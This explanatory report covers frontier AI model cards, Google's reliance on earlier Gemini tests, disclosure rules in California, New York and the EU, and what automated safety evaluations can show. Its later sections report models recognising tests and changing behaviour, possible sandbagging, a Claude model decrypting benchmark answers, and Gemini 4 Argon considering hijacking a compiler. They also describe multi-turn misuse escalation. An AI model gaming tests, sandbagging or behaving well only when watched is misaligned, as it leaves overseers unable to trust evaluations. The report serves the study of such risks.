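Google's best argument for relying on earlier tests concerns dangerous capabilities. Full tests take time, so Google doesn't run them on every model. Instead it relies on a "safety buffer", the gap between the alert threshold and the critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind reasons in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card that if a frontier model doesn't reach the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the CCL.

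This depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that capability could be measured on a single scale, with an alert threshold *a* and a CCL at *c*. If models improve by *g* points a month and the next full test is *t* months away, a model just below the alert threshold is safe to build on only if

*a* + *gt* < *c*.

Suppose the alert threshold is 70, the critical capability level (CCL) is 100 and tests are six months apart. If the last model tested scored just under 70 and models improve by 4 points a month, the next one tested will score about 94, still below the CCL. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, a model could cross the CCL in less than four months, well before the next test. To test models before they reach the CCL, Google would then have to test more often or lower the alert threshold to 52.

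The argument also assumes that the tests measure a model's full ability. If they understate it by 10 points, a model that seems to be at 70 is at 80, and its successors would reach 104 within six months even at the slower rate of progress. This scale is hypothetical. Google doesn't publish the size of the buffer, and it leaves the length of the interval out of the card.

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. It may also update a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical capability level (CCL). Raising the threshold could be reasonable if the old one was too cautious, but it would leave a smaller buffer for the next model. The company that wants to release the model being tested would also be the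 one judging how far it is from the CCL.

When Google updates a model it has already assessed, the framework also requires a full assessment if the new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which is a good safeguard against many small improvements adding up unnoticed. The content safety tables lack this safeguard because each compares a model only with its immediate predecessor. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and it has become harder to check how Google applies the rule.

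For Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash Live, Google argued that the new model was less capable than a Pro model that had passed safety testing. This assumes that a model that is weaker overall is also weaker in the dangerous domains, which isn't guaranteed. For example, after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, the older and smaller Gemini 3 Flash still ranked first on a leaderboard for legal work by Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional tasks.

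By May, Google could no longer make that argument. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.9% on a test of financial analysis, against 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it did worse on abstract reasoning. Google argued instead that the model had no "material increases in performance" in the domains its framework covers. It made the same claim in July for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, against 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The framework covers machine learning research, which is not the same as engineering. Google may have had results that justified the claim, but it didn't publish any. It ran extra cyber tests on both Flash models because earlier models had reached the alert threshold for cyber and the buffer no longer applied.

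Google next reported a full assessment for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came out on 13 August, about three weeks after 3.6 Flash. It reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had not done in February. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL, so in one sense the buffer worked as intended. But either 3.7 Flash was a large advance over a model released three weeks earlier, or 3.6 Flash was already near or past the alert threshold when Google released it based on February's tests. Google had revised its framework in the meantime, so a change in the threshold may also be part of the explanation.

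Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 2 September, and Google DeepMind relied on the test results for 3.7 Flash. Those tests were only weeks old, but 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both CBRN and cyber, and the buffer argument applies only to a model that has stayed below them. In these two domains, Google's confidence in 3.8 Flash therefore depends entirely on its finding that the model is not materially more capable than 3.7 Flash, and the card contains no results to support that finding.

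### The case for referring back

Google's index, *Model cards*, lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026. If every card repeated every field, most of the text would be identical, and a reader who knew the Gemini 3 Pro card would have to search for the few new sentences. Referring to an earlier card can make changes easier to see. It also prevents some errors, since the stale footnotes are all in text that Google copied.

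Referring readers to an earlier card works only if a link reliably means that nothing has changed, and Google doesn't use links that way. It also doesn't consistently use them to save space. The cards for Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite repeat five sentences about the advantages of Google's own chips, then link to another card for the limitations. The limitations field in the Gemini 3 Pro card is 36 words long, and the sentence that replaces it in the 3.1 Pro card is 18, so the link saves only 18 words.

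A better defence of these references is that the models share a foundation. Google states that every later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family is based on Gemini 3 Pro. This justifies referring the reader to an earlier card for the architecture and much of the training data, but it is a weaker reason to do so for behaviour. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google planned to publish a fuller safety report only "once per model family". An AI governance expert replied that versions with further training can behave very differently from the model they came from. Google's own results support this point. Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on 3.7 Flash and came out 20 days later, yet it did noticeably worse on the multilingual safety test.

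Referring to an earlier card is still better than publishing nothing. The same Fortune article noted that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

### How other developers reuse earlier work

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is for a quicker and cheaper relative of Grok 4. xAI says that it reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, lists the 12 kinds of crime that the test covers, and gives new results. It also says which conclusions it carried over: its assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks are "unchanged from that of Grok 4". The reader can therefore distinguish a repeated method, a new result and an old conclusion. The card is seven pages long, including the references, so this doesn't take much room.

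The new tests also revealed a weakness that a link to the earlier card would not have shown. Grok 4 Fast can answer without reasoning first, and on a test of whether models lie under pressure, it was dishonest 63% of the time in that mode, compared with 47% when it reasoned. xAI recommends that developers who need truthful answers keep reasoning on and add an instruction to be truthful. Even this card has a stale sentence about how xAI trains "Grok 4 Code".

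For its September appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reran Astra on the updated test, which is better than referring readers to the old figures. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic relies on a separate Risk Report. This avoids repeating a long argument, but readers then have to check how far the report already accounted for the new model.

### What an adequate reference would contain

Whatever the law requires, a developer that refers readers to an earlier card should cite a fixed, dated version and link to a copy that won't change. It should also state what it retested on the new model and what it did not, and list the known differences between the models, including differences in training, inputs, outputs and safeguards.

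"Same as Gemini 3 Pro" would be enough for a field such as hardware, but for the risks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google could have written something like this: "See the Gemini 3 Pro card, version of 18 November 2025. We tested jailbreak resistance again, with the results below. We did not test long conversations again." A developer would be most reluctant to print the last sentence, but it would also be the most useful one to a company building a chatbot for long conversations, because the company would know what to test for itself.

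## What do laws and public commitments require a card to disclose?

None of the main laws and public commitments on frontier AI would require Google to tell readers that it had not retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in long conversations. California requires large developers to publish a safety summary when they release a new frontier model, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but these summaries need to cover only catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for much more detail about testing, but most of it goes to a regulator rather than to the public.

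### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Google and several other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope. Each report should include the model's safety evaluations, limitations that affect how people should use it, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

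They also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports, so the commitments cover methods as well as results. Google's paragraph on the red teaming of Gemini 3.1 Pro does not meet that standard.

The commitments apply to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2, but the meaning of "current" is open to argument. If it means July 2023, the commitments apply to nearly every major model since. If it means the time of a model's release, a company whose new model is slightly weaker than a competitor's does not have to publish a report. The companies also set no deadline for publication, although the introduction mentions publishing test results as part of making sure that products are safe before release.

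The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. State laws now cover catastrophic risks but not fairness or bias, so there is a good case that the rest of the promises still apply.

In May 2024, 16 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed a second set of commitments, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks and to be open about how it applied the framework. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society, but they would still share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

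The signatories also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all". A company that used no outside testers could keep this promise by saying so. The signatories reaffirmed that they would publicly report capabilities and limitations, but did not promise to publish a report for each model or the results of particular tests.

### Two releases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in late March 2025, without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the card had still not appeared a week later. Google also didn't answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. It had given earlier Gemini models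 to the British institute, and the Seoul signatories had agreed to answer questions of this kind.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out about three weeks after the model and was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked red teaming results on topics such as biological weapons. He thought that Google either hadn't finished its tests or had decided to withhold the results until the full release. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It promised a longer technical report with the final version.

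The public could use the model for three weeks without any safety results for it, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. Google's argument still had merit, since the White House commitments have no deadline and a preview is arguably not yet a full release. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any card. It had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. According to Fortune, the company did not respond to questions about whether a card existed or would appear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no results.

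Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, an xAI competitor, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results meant more safeguards were needed. Hendrycks did not answer these questions in his statement.

Soon after Grok 4's release, users found that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained the cause, changed the model's instructions and published the changes. Grok 4 had no model card at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had tested for anything similar. A card might not have mentioned the behaviour, since xAI's tests might not have caught it. xAI published a card later.

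Both companies eventually published something, perhaps partly because of the criticism. The commitments contain no penalty for publishing late or not at all.

### Which releases need a report in California and New York

California passed *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and the legislature gave inconsistent voluntary reporting as one of its reasons. The law requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report can be part of a model card or system card.

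The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company therefore can't exempt a model by pointing to a stronger one, which is how OpenAI justified calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". But developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't tell which models the law covers.

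Calling a release a preview wouldn't avoid the duty either. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had met the computing threshold, Google would probably have needed a report on the first day of the preview.

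Limited releases are harder to classify. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cybersecurity defenders before its general release. If the defenders were using the model for their own work rather than mainly to evaluate it, the report would have been due when they got access.

Each large developer also has some say over which updates need a new report. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified". A developer that sets a high threshold could release a series of small updates with few reports.

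Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires a report before or at deployment of new and substantially modified models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

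The New York law does not treat companies that only use or build on other companies' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank that builds a chatbot on Gemini through Google's API would therefore not need to publish its own report, and its customers would have to rely on Google's.

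### What the state reports must contain

For most frontier developers, the Californian report is only a basic description. It must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk
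- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to follow their own safety framework

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with CBRN weapons, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

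SB 53's disclosure requirements exclude most of what the Gemini cards report under content safety. Google publishes these results voluntarily, but a developer could leave out every result on hate speech, harassment, self-harm and unjustified refusals and still comply with the law.

SB 53 also requires little detail about methods. A developer has to summarise its assessments, but the law doesn't mention the number of prompts, the grader, the checkpoint or the state of the safeguards. It encourages companies to follow or exceed industry best practice but doesn't require them to.

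The rule on outside evaluators is similarly loose. A developer must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't have to name them, describe their access or publish their reports. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 mentions evaluators and may come close to meeting this rule, even though it doesn't name them or report their findings. However, if their work formed part of xAI's own risk assessment, the company would also have to summarise the results.

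Under SB 53, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, in a card or elsewhere, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. Those of any size must describe and justify the removals as far as they safely can, so readers of a card would at least learn that something is missing. They must also keep the full version for five years.

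Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. If a company uses a powerful model internally for months before release, the state may know about the risks long before the public can read its card.

### What the EU's regulator sees

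The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from highly capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet these duties. Companies choose whether to sign it.

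CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says EU regulators will assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. But the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing the Code still gives a company a strong reason to produce the documents it describes.

The most important of these is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. For each relevant evaluation, the company must explain what the tasks were, how it ran and scored them, how it got the model to show its full ability, and how the results vary between versions and settings. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and supply more if the AI Office asks.

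Random samples would help with some of the problems in the Gemini cards. Five answers would show what the prompts look like and how the model usually responds, though they are far too few to estimate a grader's error rate. A larger set would let the AI Office label some answers itself and compare its labels with the developer's.

The company must also describe the access and resources it gave outside evaluators, explain why it chose them and attach any reports that confidentiality allows. If it used none, it must justify that. Google's summaries of red teaming lack many of these details, although the Code requires them only for systemic risks.

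The public is entitled to much less. A signatory must publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. It must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but is not specifically required to describe methods or outside testing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California requires disclosure on the developer's website, while the EU requires it directly to regulators.

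| | California's SB 53, for large developers | EU Code, report to the AI Office | EU Code, public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it is due** | Before or at deployment | By market release; up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | No fixed date |
| **Test methods** | A summary of the assessments | How the company ran and scored each relevant test, with samples | Not specified |
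| **Test results** | A summary | All relevant results | A high-level description |
| **Outside testing** | The extent of it | Access, choice of evaluators and available reports, or reasons for having none | Not specified |
| **Use of an earlier model's assessment** | Not addressed | Allowed with a justification | No summary needed if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" |

Companies that build on a model may be able to get information that its card leaves out. Under another chapter of the Code, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories keep documentation on every general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories share information with these companies and with the AI Office. A business that needs more detail than a Gemini card provides may therefore be able to get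 it from Google directly.

The Code also gives some outside evaluators free access to a company's most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The company may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a serious security risk. This access could eventually produce more public evidence than the summaries do, because the evaluators would decide what to publish.

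### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

SB 53 does not specify whether a company may rely on tests of an earlier model. It requires the developer to summarise assessments made under its own framework, so whether earlier tests are enough depends largely on what that framework permits. Google's framework allows the company to argue that a new model is not materially more capable than one it has already tested. A card that summarised this argument might satisfy the law without any new test results, if the argument wasn't misleading.

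Under the Code, a signatory doesn't have to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and can refer the AI Office to reports it has already submitted. It can also cover several models in one report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. Referring to earlier reports in this way is safer than the chain of links in the Gemini cards, because the regulator already has the earlier report and every update must come with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

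The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models has a larger effect on the public. If a new model meets the Code's criteria when compared with a "safe reference model", the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release for the risk covered by the comparison. The company must justify the comparison to the AI Office, but others may not see the justification.

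Siméon Campos, founder of the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause" in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. He presents it as one of the provisions that keep the Code focused on the frontier. The clause is sensible if it spares a company from writing a long public report on a small translation model. But readers often want to check whether a new model is as safe as an old one, and in these cases the company can settle that with the regulator in private.

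### Do the rules distinguish automated from human testing?

None of these texts requires a company to label each published result as automated or human, the way Google does in its content safety tables. SB 53 doesn't mention the distinction. The White House commitments come closer to requiring human testers, since the companies promised red teaming that draws on "independent domain experts".

The Code gives automated evaluations as an example of "lighter-touch" tests, which companies run at set points during a model's life. These tests don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations. If the results raise concerns, the company should test more widely or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

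A full assessment must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. The Code's examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. The Code doesn't require people to do the open-ended testing, so a company could argue that using an attacker model such as GPT-Red is enough. The AI Office would at least know that a model did the testing, because the company must explain in its Model Report how it ran and scored each test.

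### Audits, penalties and the White House accord

Even a complete report is only the developer's account unless someone else checks it. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't. New York also dropped audits from the final version of its RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315, however, requires annual audits from 2028.

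Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without independent verification, California will be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The state could easily see that a report was missing, as with Grok 4, but would have much more trouble finding out that a developer had summarised its tests too favourably. The law protects employees who report violations or serious dangers, so the state might hear about a misleading card from someone who worked on the tests. MultiState notes that New York left such protections out of its law.

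The fines are small for large developers. Under SB 53, California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer. Smaller companies must also publish a basic report, but they face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they don't. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A public lawsuit over a misleading card could still cost a company more in lost customers than the fine.

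There has been little enforcement of these laws so far. California's took effect in January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. New York can't enforce its law until 2027, when the attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will share enforcement. The EU's rules for new models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine their providers until August 2026. Campos expected the AI Office to start enforcing the rules gradually and focus on some areas first.

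The most recent commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also voluntary. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. An auditor with good access could check claims that readers of a card have to take on trust, but the public would benefit directly only if the companies published the findings.

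## What can a reader conclude from automated results alone?

Until outside auditors publish more of their findings, readers have to judge most models by the developer's own figures. For the Gemini models' content safety, most of those figures come from automated tests. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests treating a safety evaluation like any other scientific experiment and asking what the test measured and which claims that supports. Automated results can support a narrow claim well, but each broader claim depends on a further assumption.

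| Claim | What else must be true | Can automated results show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored better than its predecessor on these prompts | Both models faced the same prompts, grader and settings, and the gap is too large to be chance | Yes, if the developer publishes the details |
| It follows the policy more often in ordinary use | The prompts resemble real use, the grader counts the right failures, and the model behaves the same way outside tests | Partly |
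| It resists determined misuse | The test attacks were as good as those of real attackers | Partly, if the attacks adapt to the model's answers |
| It is safe to deploy | The tests would have caught any serious problem, and the remaining risk is acceptable | No |

### A better score than the last model

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations from November, is frank about how little a comparison between two models establishes. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". ("Evals" are evaluations.)

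A small gap between two models' scores may be due to chance or to the grader's mistakes, and a grader with a consistent bias can create a large one. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Anthropic warns that AI graders may favour longer answers, or answers from models made by the same company. A grader may also pass an answer because it includes a warning, even if the rest of the answer is harmful. If a new model writes longer answers than the old one and adds more warnings, its score could improve without its answers becoming safer.

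Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers who study users' wellbeing to check graders against human experts and report how often the two agree. It also asks them to read a sample of the conversations themselves and to consider using a different model as the grader from the one they are testing.

With these precautions, automated tests are good at detecting changes between models, including unwelcome ones. In 2025 they showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke Google's content policies more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google published the results for both the preview and the final version in its June card, as changes from the older model:

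| Test | Preview | General release | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | +4.1% | +8.7% | Lower |
| Multilingual safety | −0.49% | +1.55% | Lower |
| Image-to-text safety | +9.6% | +12.9% | Lower |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1% | +12.7% | Higher |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1% | +33.5% | Higher |

Google confirmed that some of the decline was real. The violations its reviewers found mostly came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. Google said it had trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely, and they were more willing to answer prompts that earlier models had wrongly refused. The large gain in the last row fits that explanation.

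A few red teamers could have noticed that the new model was more willing to write hateful dialogue for a novel, but they would have struggled to measure the change. Google's assurance evaluations, which use prompts hidden from the model team, found the new model's safety "similar" to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reader who had only that summary would have missed the regression. The two kinds of test may have used very different prompts, or Google may count a fairly large change as similar. Google gives no figures for the assurance evaluations, so readers can't tell whether either explanation is right.

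The difference in the table between the preview and the general release could mean that the model got worse or that the test changed. The preview figures match the ones the press had already reported, so Google may have copied them from an older version of the test. Google says in the same card that it has since improved its evaluations.

### From the test set to ordinary use

A good test score predicts good behaviour in ordinary use only if the test counts the right failures. Anthropic's main example is the refusal rate. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to the company, a model could do well on a test about suicide and self-harm by refusing every question. Someone in crisis would then get neither support nor directions to human help, which Anthropic counts as a failure. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants a model to help with legitimate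 requests while withholding the operational details that would enable harm, and it says a flat refusal is rarely the right answer.

Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, as Google does in its Gemini tables. But these two rates don't show whether the model said anything useful to the person in crisis.

The prompts also have to resemble what people ask. Anthropic notes that harm can come from innocent requests, such as a question about the right drug dose, as well as malicious ones. A test with only malicious requests would not detect wrong doses. In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic also advises against using the API to test for risks in a consumer chatbot, since the two can behave differently.

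A perfect score shows how much depends on the prompts. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, which is the minimum Anthropic suggests for a simple single-turn test of wellbeing. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

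(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

If people send the model ten million similar requests a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 harmful answers a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 30,000. To bring the upper bound down to 100 a day, the developer would need to run about 300,000 prompts without a failure. Anthropic suggests at least 100 test items for complex conversations, and a perfect score on 100 conversations is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%.

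This bound holds only if the prompts are like a random sample of real requests, and test prompts rarely are. Developers often choose difficult prompts, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than the test suggests. But a test can also leave out a category of requests. Suppose 2% of real requests are in a language the test doesn't cover, and the model fails on 5% of those requests. That would add 10,000 failures a day, but the model could still get a perfect score on the test. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

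A developer can look for such gaps by comparing its prompts with actual traffic, but readers of a Gemini card can't because they don't know what the prompts are.

Some automated scores aren't meant to predict how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic measured eight kinds of misleading behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored each one even in sessions where it was unlikely to come up, so it says the scores are most useful for comparing models. A score of 1% doesn't mean that users will be misled in 1% of their sessions.

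### When a model recognises the test

Even realistic prompts can give misleading results if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A model may mention the test in its answer or chain of thought, or researchers may find signs of awareness only in its internal activity.

A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't by itself invalidate a result. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes this awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. If a model recognised every test but never changed its behaviour, its results would still be a good guide to how it behaves in real use.

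In practice, models do sometimes change their behaviour, and the effect on the score depends on the test. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports three findings and concerns from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report:

- In some scenarios, the company's models recognised an evaluation and acted differently, which weakens the evidence from tests of behaviour.
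- Models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.
- A model could "sandbag", meaning deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous capabilities. People might instruct it to, or it might do so on its own, for example to improve its chances of being released.

Recognising a test can also raise a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified a benchmark and decrypted the answers. The benchmark was meant to measure how well models find obscure information on the web, which it did not do in those cases.

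For Gemini 4 Argon, Mowshowitz lists much higher evaluation awareness among his main findings from Google's safety report. He considers it unclear how much this affected the results, with evidence in both directions. He also quotes reasoning in which Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software. Argon decided against it, giving as its reason that the hijacking would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. One example can't show how often this happens, or whether Argon would have behaved worse if it had ruled out being observed.

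Anthropic has published more precise figures, but they leave a similar gap. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the awareness seems to have influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. The 43% figure is therefore a good reason to be less confident in the audit results, but readers can't use it to correct them.

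Developers could estimate how much a test-like appearance changes a model's behaviour by running the same task in a version that looks like a test and one that looks like real work, then comparing the results. The comparison can't be conclusive, because the model may recognise both versions as tests. Realistic tests can also be dangerous to run. According to Ryan, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. Testing an agent without internet access is safer but less realistic.

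Evaluation awareness probably matters less for the simplest content safety tests. A model that has learned to refuse blunt requests for hate speech will probably refuse them from real users too. It matters more for tests of deception, dangerous capabilities and unsupervised work, where a model could benefit from behaving well only when observed.

### Resistance to determined misuse

A violation rate is an average over many prompts, but an attacker needs only one that works. If one phrasing in a million gets past a model's refusals, the violation rate will be close to zero, yet anyone who learns that phrasing can use it until the developer fixes the problem. The 0.3% bound doesn't limit an attacker's success rate, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

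A reader can therefore conclude that a model resists misuse only if they know that the test attacks were about as good as real attackers' attempts. Testing with an attacker model that adapts to the answers comes much closer to meeting this condition than testing with a fixed set of prompts, particularly if the developer reports how many attempts the attacker model made.

Attackers also spread harmful requests over several messages. Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that people extract harmful information "through gradual escalation", so a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each of the user's questions could seem harmless, but together they show that the user is planning a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people.

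Automated tests can cover this kind of attack. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has one model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, which is a stricter measure than the share of its messages that are safe.

In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to say how they may differ from real people and to check them against real use where possible. Still, a simulated conversation is much better evidence than none.

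A model may also be harder to misuse in a finished product with safeguards than when tested alone. Testers can measure how much a safeguard helps by running the same attacks with and without it. Anthropic calls this a causal test, as opposed to an observational one, which only records how the model behaves.

### Safe to deploy

Whether to release a model depends on how much risk is acceptable, which tests cannot determine, and on who will have access and with what safeguards. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity defenders two weeks before releasing it to the public. The same test results could reasonably justify one of those releases but not the other.

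The decision also depends on whether the tests would have caught a serious problem. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, calls this a "reliability claim". Anthropic relied on such a claim when it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk from misalignment, and it was only "moderately confident" in it. METR's first report on frontier risks also relied on such claims. The post argues that current evidence doesn't strongly support reliability claims. Some of that evidence comes from auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and see whether a separate team can find it.

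The strength of the reliability claim makes a large difference. Suppose that before testing there is a probability *π* that a model has a serious hidden flaw, that the tests would catch such a flaw with probability *s*, and that a model without the flaw always passes. The probability that a model has the flaw even though it passed is

*π*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *πs*).

If *π* is 10% and the tests catch 95% of such flaws, passing reduces the probability of a flaw to about 0.6%. If they catch only half, passing reduces it only to 5.3%. The clean result in the model card would look the same in either case. A developer could estimate *s* from auditing games, but flaws planted by researchers may be easier to find than flaws that arise in training.

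Developers also often leave out the reasoning that connects their results to their decision. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. Their models often seem to do well on tests of dangerous capabilities, but the companies usually don't explain why such results indicate safety.

Mowshowitz sees a general trend towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then judges the results as a whole. He thinks this can work if the company has a strong safety culture, and will fail completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He thinks the three leading companies have made reasonable practical decisions so far, but notes that none of them will commit to anything. A reader who accepts a holistic verdict is therefore trusting the judgment of the people who made it, as well as the test results.

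### Checks from outside the company

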